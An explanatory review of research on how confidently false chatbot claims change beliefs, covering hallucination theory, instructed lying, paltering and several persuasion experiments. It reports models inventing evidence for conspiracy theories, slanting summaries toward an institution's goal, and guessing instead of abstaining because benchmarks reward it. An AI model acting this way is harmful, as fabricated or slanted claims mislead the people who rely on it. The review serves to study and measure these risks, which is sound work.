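# Do Confidently False Chatbot Claims Persuade People, One by One and Across a Population?

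## What is a confidently false chatbot claim, and how is its effect on belief measured?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. It uses a large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Later rounds of training push the model towards helpful and accurate answers, and many chatbots can search the web before answering, but their answers can still be fluent and false.

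A confidently false claim is a false statement that a chatbot, for whatever reason, presents as fact with no sign of doubt. Researchers have begun to measure how much such claims change people's beliefs, mostly in randomized experiments. Whether those changes add up to an effect across a whole population is a separate, harder question.

### Hallucination, lying on instruction and paltering

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces without being instructed to mislead. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked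 for context.

A false claim is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to accept it as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses this standard definition. It is debatable whether a model believes anything, but in most persuasion experiments the intention clearly belongs to whoever wrote the model's instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories. When one participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, the model endorsed the theory and invented evidence for it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also counts falsehoods as lies when the instructions don't mention lying, such as those from a model told to act as a salesperson who must sell no matter what.

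A chatbot can also mislead with true statements, a practice known as paltering. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations sets of six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. In a second version, the instructions added an institution's goal, such as increasing adoption. The models seldom dropped the unwelcome facts, but they tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe the evidence more positively. For example, calling an $8,900 maximum "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it seem smaller. The study did not test the summaries on readers, so it does not show whether they misled anyone. Paltering belongs beside hallucination and lying because it can leave people with beliefs that are just as false, and because a fact-checker who goes sentence by sentence will find nothing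 to correct.

Readers often cannot tell a hallucination from an instructed lie, since both can be written in the same even tone. But a model instructed to persuade uses the whole conversation to argue for a conclusion, while a hallucinated birthday isn't part of any such argument. Experiments with instructed falsehoods therefore show how much a chatbot can change a belief when instructed to, which is probably more than a stray error does.

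### Why a wrong answer sounds like a right one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, was at Georgia Tech. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Their account has two stages.

The trouble starts with pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so errors there fade with more data. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. To make this exact, the researchers turned the model into a judge of validity: it passes a statement if it would generate that statement with a probability above a set threshold. They then proved that

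error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate as a judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates, and pretraining drives δ towards zero. The factor of two comes from the make-up of the judging test. Half of it consists of errors drawn evenly from the pool, so any one error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge passes that error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice as much.

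A model can hallucinate even if its training text contains no errors. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is higher than abstaining only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point,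 75% for three, and 90% for nine.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, but if each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

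The theorem is about pretrained models, and it is valid given its assumptions. The claim that test scores make hallucination persist in finished products rests on a less rigorous argument, that developers select and tune models by those scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the claim more directly. It reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

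Models have also become better at declining to answer. In November 2025, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. On the harder question set of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning that of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 4% and declined or partly answered the rest. The third-lowest rate was 14%.

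The exam comparison explains why a model answers when it should decline. It explains less well why the guess comes without an "I think", because Kalai and colleagues sort answers into right, wrong and abstained, with no category for hedged guesses. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research that found models favour decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and report confidence averaging 94%, however good or bad their explanations are.

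*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined how five models that anyone can download worded their answers to 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge, and only 2.1% used words such as "definitely". False chatbot claims therefore sound confident mostly because they lack hedges. The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but wording separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the unhedged answers did contain a mild qualifier, because the coders classed "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. The instructions also asked for concise answers, which may have reduced hedging.

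### Measuring a change in belief

Studies usually measure belief with a slider. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and an LLM condensed it into one sentence. The participant rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"), talked with a chatbot that argued against the theory, and then rated the same sentence again. The persuasion effect is the number of points by which the conversation changed the rating.

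The observed change in belief can differ from the change the conversation caused. The study kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have given a higher rating than they would on another day, and their next rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between, a pattern called regression to the mean. To account for this, the study randomly assigned some participants to a control group that talked with the chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs, so the groups differed at the start only by chance. If belief falls by 14 points after the conversation about the theory and by 2 points after the one about pets, the persuasion effect is 12 points.

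The chemtrails experiments had no such control group, because earlier studies of this design had found almost no change in their control groups. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for their theory or one that argued against it. Drift can distort the size of each group's shift but not the gap between the groups. If everyone's belief rose by two points for some unrelated reason, the chatbot arguing for the theory would seem two points more persuasive than it was, and the one arguing against it two points less.

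Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen subset what the experimenters intended. The results did not change, and even paying people to respond as the researchers expected had no consistent effect. These were political science surveys that did not involve a chatbot. *Just the Facts* did test an AI, and in one condition the researchers told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds. The effect held up, which is evidence against a demand effect as the explanation, though the warning could have made some people more obliging and others more guarded, and the two reactions might have canceled out.

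Asking people the same question before and after treatment could bias estimates, since they may want to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) present evidence that it makes estimates more precise without biasing them. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes this evidence as compelling.

Results measured on different scales can't be compared directly. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) asked whether feminism has "not gone far enough" (0) or gone "too far" (10). One point on that scale covers the same share of the range as ten points on the slider, but the question asks about an attitude, so no answer is false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the instructions allowed the model to lie, and its goal was to get the participant to choose a particular answer to a question. An effect on choices is measured as a percentage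 of choices.

Many papers also convert points into standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. This can make an effect look larger. Costello and colleagues admitted only people whose initial ratings were between 25 and 75, which kept those ratings close together, so an average fall of 12.1 points equaled 1.06 standard deviations. In a sample with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same fall would equal about 0.4.

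### What a ten-point shift means

An average shift of 10 points does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds. For example, 100 readers might all rate a false claim at 30, meaning they think it is probably untrue, and then read a chatbot's case for it.

| What happens to the 100 readers | Average shift | Readers above 50 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 move from 30 to 40 | +10 | 0 |
| 20 move from 30 to 80, and 80 stay put | +10 | 20 |
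| 40 move from 30 to 60, 20 drop from 30 to 20, and 40 stay put | +10 | 40 |

The average is the same in every row, but the number of people who now lean towards the false claim ranges from 0 to 40. That number also depends on where people start. If all 100 had started at 45, the small uniform shift in the top row would have moved all of them past the midpoint.

Real data are uneven in this way. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants did not change their belief in 22.1% of cases. In the first chemtrails experiment, the average shifts were similar in size whether the chatbot argued for or against the theory, but 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when it argued against, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. These shares are more useful than the mean for judging the risk that a few people will act on a false belief.

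Measured shifts in individual belief describe only the people who talked to the chatbot. Suppose 2,000 of a town's 100,000 adults talk to a chatbot that raises their belief in a false claim by 10 points on average. Average belief across the town rises by 0.2 points. If another 2,000 talk to a chatbot that lowers belief in the same claim by 10 points, the net effect on the town is zero, although 4,000 people have had a conversation that moved beliefs. The effect on each person, the number of people reached and the net effect on the population are therefore separate quantities. An experiment measures the effect on each person, but it sets the number reached by giving every participant a conversation, and it does not observe what everyone else in the town is reading.

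## Can a chatbot talk people into false beliefs as easily as true ones?

True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so a chatbot arguing for the truth should have the stronger case, and people who can tell strong arguments from weak ones should find it more persuasive. But a chatbot arguing for a falsehood can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, which could make it just as persuasive. The truth advantage is how much more a chatbot persuades people when it argues for a true claim than when it argues for a false one.

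The chemtrails conversation comes from the most direct test of this question, a set of four experiments with 3,996 American adults. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the chemtrails paper, reported three of the experiments, and a July 2026 revision added the fourth. Among undecided people, a chatbot free to invent evidence raised belief in conspiracy theories when it argued for them about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them.

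### The same theory argued both ways

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting rating between 25 and 75, and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A random draw decided whether the chatbot argued for or against the theory. Either way, it was told to make the most compelling case possible, argue as a confident expert, and invent supporting evidence if needed. In the experiments with GPT-4o, conversations typically lasted five or six minutes, with participants writing about 120 words and the model roughly 800 to 1,250.

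Choosing undecided people makes the comparison fair. If the researchers had tried to win over sceptics and to talk believers out of their views, any difference in persuasion might have come from who the people were rather than whether what they heard was true.

The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points on average when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. In the second experiment, 814 people talked to the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The standard model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the modified one, so OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference.

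Neither gap between the two directions was statistically significant. That doesn't prove the effects are equal, but the published margins of error limit how large a truth advantage could be. In the first experiment, they put the real gap between about 1 point in favour of the truth and 4 points in favour of the conspiracy theory. In the second, the range is from about 4 points in favour of the truth to 2 points in favour of the theory. The truth advantage could be slightly larger than these ranges suggest, because there was no control group and any general upward drift in belief would mask part of it.

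Whether the chatbot changed belief more by arguing for a conspiracy theory or against it varied by theory. Arguing for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 raised belief in them by 20.5 points, and arguing against them lowered it by 17.5. Belief that 9/11 was an inside job rose by 19.2 points or fell by 26.0, but only 43 people chose that theory, so those figures are rough. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered moved in the same direction as belief in the one discussed.

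Participants also thought better of the chatbot that argued for their theory. In the first experiment they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against, and they said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more when the chatbot argued for the theory (0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). The second experiment produced the same pattern. Being misled therefore gave these users little cause to go elsewhere next time. One likely reason for the higher ratings is that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot arguing against the theory had to contradict them.

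### Large shifts and corrections

The chatbot did cause large changes of mind more often when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, shifts of 40 points or more were about twice as common when it argued against a theory as when it argued for one, and the difference was similar in the fourth experiment. Small shifts were more common when the chatbot argued in favour. Many people came to think a theory might have some truth in it after the chatbot argued for it, and a smaller number gave a theory up almost completely after hearing the case against it.

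The scale may explain part of this. Participants' average starting rating was about 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. A 40-point fall was possible only from a starting rating of 40 or above, and a 40-point rise only from 60 or below.

The new conspiracy beliefs were also easy to reverse right away. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the chatbot might have used false or fabricated information, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief in the theory ended 5.8 points below where it had started in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second.

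This correction was close to ideal because it came within minutes and the second chatbot had the full transcript and the instructions behind the original arguments. Someone misled at home gets no such correction unless they happen to check. Since the researchers corrected every misled participant before they left, the experiments can't show how long a false belief lasts when nobody corrects it.

### Allowing only accurate claims

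In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it was told to argue for a theory, its average effect dropped from 11.9 points to 4.55. When it argued against a theory, it was about as persuasive as before.

The model's claims did become more accurate. Costello and colleagues had an AI fact-checker with web access score each claim from 0 to 100 and counted claims scoring below 40 as false. Of the claims supporting conspiracy theories, 22.8% were false under the original instructions and 5.9% under the new ones.

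Some of the drop in persuasion came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory less persuasively than before. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the failures to comply, but their figures suggest a more even split. For the overall average to be 4.55 points, the conversations in which the model complied must have averaged nearly 8, so weaker arguments account for roughly 4 of the 7 points lost.

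When the model has to stick to accurate claims, it is better at persuading people of the truth than of falsehoods, but the advantage is modest among comparable conversations. In cases where the model would have followed either instruction, arguing against a theory was 3.1 points more effective than arguing for it, and the low end of the margin of error was close to zero.

Accurate claims can mislead too. In each experiment, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the highest accuracy scores. When the model had no accuracy instruction, these conversations still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the overall averages. One explanation is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Another is that some theories have more true facts in their favour, and the model may have stayed accurate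 mainly when arguing for those.

The researchers present the instruction as a proof of concept. It does not protect against someone who wants to mislead people, because that person writes the chatbot's instructions.

### Four newer models

The fourth experiment compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,272 people to one model, kept each developer's default safeguards, and again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the model was told to argue for the conspiracy theory.

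| Model | Argued for the theory as instructed | Supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so most people who were supposed to hear a case for their theory heard one against it. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the other three models is far bigger than any gap between true and false claims in the earlier experiments. How much a chatbot misleads undecided people therefore depends heavily on whether it follows the instruction. Default safeguards can prevent it from doing so, although those of the other three models didn't.

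When told to argue against a theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was thus somewhat better at promoting conspiracy theories and Gemini at countering them. Averaged over the three, belief shifted by about 20 points in each direction. But the social media posts that participants wrote changed far more after a chatbot argued against a theory than after it argued for one.

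These effects are larger than GPT-4o's. The newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation, around 2,580 words, but the difference may not be due only to the models, because the participants were also younger on average than in the first two experiments. More false claims did not go with more persuasion, since Claude made them about half as often as Grok or Gemini and raised belief the most.

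### Quiz questions with a known answer

Conspiracy theories are an imperfect substitute for false claims. Some participants chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which investigators have neither proved nor ruled out, so a chatbot arguing for it was not necessarily defending a falsehood. Quiz questions mostly avoid this problem.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paired quiz takers with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. (Some papers cite an earlier version of the same experiment under Philipp Schoenegger's name, so the two shouldn't be counted separately.) Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, on trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned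 money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. A control group took the quiz alone.

A follow-up study used another LLM, DeepSeek v3, and had its own control group. It replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the share of questions that quiz takers answered correctly.

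| Persuader | No persuader | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude changed accuracy slightly more when it argued for wrong answers (down 15.1 percentage points) than when it argued for right ones (up 12.2 points). But people who took the quiz alone already got 70% right, so accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

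Claude was more persuasive when it argued honestly than when it argued dishonestly, relative to the number of answers it could change in each case. Its honest arguments eliminated 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, while its dishonest ones led people to answer wrongly 22% of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

A third way to compare the two is by odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. People on their own gave about 2.4 right answers per wrong answer. That rose to 4.7 when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 1.2 when it argued for the wrong one, a change of about a factor of two each way. DeepSeek raised the odds by a factor of 1.7 and lowered them by a factor of 2.2, so it had more effect when it argued for the wrong answer.

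The size and even the direction of the truth advantage thus depend on the measure. The measures would agree if people started at 50%, with equal room to move either way, and Liu and colleagues recommend questions of that difficulty for future studies. The conspiracy experiments come close to this because they start with undecided people, so their finding of rough equality is easier to interpret.

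The quiz also compared Claude with human persuaders, and Claude's advantage over them was larger when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 3.5 percentage points more often than the one a person argued for when that answer was right, and 10.3 points more often when it was wrong. Even so, they picked the wrong answer on only 45.7% of the questions where Claude argued for it, and they got about 30% wrong with no persuader.

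### Wrong verdicts with a reason attached

People often ask a chatbot whether something is true and get a verdict with a sentence or two of explanation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of exchange, which is closer to an everyday hallucination than a long argument is. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines, some true and some false, from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After rating each headline, they saw an AI verdict and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

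A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an invented explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the total effect came from the verdict itself.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They suggest that false explanations, like false news, may be more novel and emotional. A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations had more room to change people's ratings. For example, when someone rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise that by at most one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. If people judge headlines better than chance, honest explanations will tend to confirm what they already think, and deceptive ones will tend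 to contradict it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that lies are inherently more convincing, especially since it was not part of the preregistered analysis plan.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, included about 600 more people, who judged trivia statements. One of its printed examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used that item as printed, some participants were marked down for believing a correct explanation, so the results for headlines deserve more weight than those for trivia.

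### Do people notice weak arguments?

One objection is that people aren't gullible. Costello and colleagues cite research showing that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do, and they give this as a reason to expect true claims to be more persuasive than false ones. If false claims are harder to defend, people should find them less convincing.

But an argument can be bad because its conclusion doesn't follow from its facts or because the facts are false. A careful reader can notice a gap in the logic without help, but spotting an invented laboratory result takes outside information that few people have at hand during a chat.

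Danry and colleagues found some evidence that people notice bad logic. They sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported the headline by describing a bus tour for a different campaign, which would not show that the event existed even if the tour were real. When a deceptive explanation of a false headline had a logical gap like this, belief was 0.35 points lower than when the logic held, a difference about as large as the extra effect of having an explanation at all.

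On true headlines, however, where a deceptive explanation has to lower belief, the researchers found no significant difference between explanations with good and bad logic. The comparison also relies on only 28 deceptive explanations, about seven for each combination of true or false headline and good or bad logic, so the flawed ones may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to logic.

There is less evidence that people notice false facts. In the first conspiracy experiment, 26.5% of the claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them, yet participants rated the arguments in favour as stronger. When the model was instructed to be accurate, its case for a theory became much less persuasive, which suggests that false claims had been compensating for a shortage of real evidence. People can judge arguments well and still be misled by a chatbot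 that makes up facts.

Still, with each further question, the quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to choose the answer Claude pushed when that answer was wrong. Their agreement with Claude did not decline significantly when the answer was right. Something in the false arguments seems to have made them wary. They showed no such growing resistance to human persuaders.

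### People who have already made up their minds

The chatbot was equally persuasive for true and false claims among people who began near the middle of the scale, with a theory they had chosen because they found it partly plausible. But someone who is sure that a claim is false may know facts that contradict the chatbot, and has more reason to look for flaws in its argument.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that true claims were more persuasive than false ones mainly when participants were already very confident of their answer, and that this difference was clearer for human persuaders than for LLMs. An undecided person may have little to check an argument against, so a false argument can look as good as a true one.

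People who are confident in a belief can still be persuaded to change it. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence point by point. Their belief fell, and the reduction lasted. The opposite test would try to talk people into a theory they firmly reject, and Costello and colleagues name sowing doubt in sceptics and entrenching believers as next steps for research. Until someone runs that test, the 12 to 14 points by which GPT-4o raised belief in its first two experiments are best read as the effect on people who were already partly open to the idea.

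## What makes a false answer convincing: the facts, the confident tone or the conversation?

If a chatbot can make a false claim about as convincing as a true one, at least to undecided people, something other than the claim's truth must make it persuasive. It could be the number of facts or apparent facts, the absence of any sign of doubt, or the conversation itself. The evidence is strongest for the facts. In several large experiments, people changed their minds more when a chatbot made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Fewer experiments have tested tone, but they show that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when the chatbot admits doubt. The evidence is weakest for conversation, because a conversation also lets a chatbot make more claims, which could explain its effect.

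### More claims, more persuasion

The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a language model that the researchers had instructed to persuade them. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The paper reports 76,977 participants, which counts people once for each experiment they joined; 42,357 different people took part.

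The model received one of eight randomly chosen instructions for each conversation. Some were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or draw out the person's views before arguing. One was to present plenty of facts and evidence, and another was only to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to persuade. Moral appeals and drawing people out did worse than the bare instruction.

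Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. They estimated that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the versions they tested, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

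However, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Telling a model to use facts may also change how it organises its case or how expert it sounds. Two other sets of experiments intervened more directly, one by removing the facts and the other by slowing the model down.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They rated their preference on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other). In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

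| Election | Participants | Gap in preference with facts | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Each gap is the difference between people who talked to a chatbot backing one candidate and those who talked to one backing the rival. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each moved its audience by half the gap. When the chatbots argued without facts, the gap shrank by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Some of that drop may be because discussing policy without evidence is unnatural, and a chatbot made to do it may argue badly in other ways too.

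The American effect was much smaller, perhaps because voters already knew so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits their other results. In Massachusetts, about 500 people discussed a less familiar subject, a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among those without strong views, the gap between people who heard the case for voting yes and those who heard the case for voting no was 22.7 points. In the presidential experiment, conversations about policy, which offer more new information, moved preferences roughly twice as much as conversations about personality.

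The experiments that slowed the model down compared it with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They paid the debaters to research their topics and offered cash prizes for persuading strangers, but the AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second.

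In a second experiment, the researchers made some of the models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. These models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and their persuasion effect fell by 4.2 points. That erased their lead over the debaters, who had by then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The number of turns hardly changed (6.4 compared with 6.5), so fewer turns can't explain the drop. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and of how well their partner understood them fell by six or seven.

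The limit changed length and speed together, so part of the drop in persuasion could come from making people wait. Most of the effect remained even with a third of the claims, when the models still shifted attitudes by nearly 10 points. This suggests that the first dozen claims persuade people far more than the next two dozen.

It isn't clear why the number of claims matters so much. Hackenburg and colleagues raise three possibilities, which they say their data can't separate. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds compelling, or people may take the list's length as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. The last possibility is the most troubling for false claims, because a list that persuades by its length would persuade just as well if half of it were invented.

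### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

Most of the claims in the *Science* experiments were accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. About 81% of the claims scored above 50, and the other 19% were mostly inaccurate.

But the settings that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, GPT-4o's March 2025 version got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared models that differed in their training or in whether the instructions allowed invention:

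| Change to the model | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instructions to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

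The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments shifted opinions by 9.4 points and made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive version would read about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about three times as many accurate ones.

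In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) conclude that persuasion and accuracy seem to trade off. The trade-off is common in these data but not inevitable. Extra training on persuasive conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and an instruction to be accurate did not make GPT-4o's arguments against conspiracy theories less persuasive.

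David Rand, a senior author of both studies, has suggested that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up. If he is right, the falsehoods are a by-product of the search for more claims and don't themselves make the model more persuasive.

The *Science* study instructed one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and the model became no more persuasive. This was a weak test of the effect of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a more informative check, the researchers compared the conditions within each experiment and found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

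The 2026 experiments also suggest that people did not discount false claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion with a fit of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The number of accurate claims alone had a fit of 0.75. If people had discounted the false claims, the accurate ones alone should have predicted persuasion better. Participants also seemed unable to tell when a partner was making things up. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had "lied or made things up", and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

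In Canada, the chatbots that avoided facts scored about five points lower on accuracy than those that used them, but they persuaded people less. The less accurate side didn't gain more support in the American experiment either. An AI fact-checker scored the chatbot backing Trump 22.5 points lower than the one backing Harris. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to her chatbot, while the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to his. The candidates differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy, but nothing in it suggests that falsehoods helped.

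The accuracy gap between the two sides varied by country. The chatbot backing the right-wing candidate scored about six points lower than its rival in Poland and about two points lower in Canada. The researchers gave 12 other models the same task with the American candidates and found the same asymmetry. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may contain more information that supports one side than the other.

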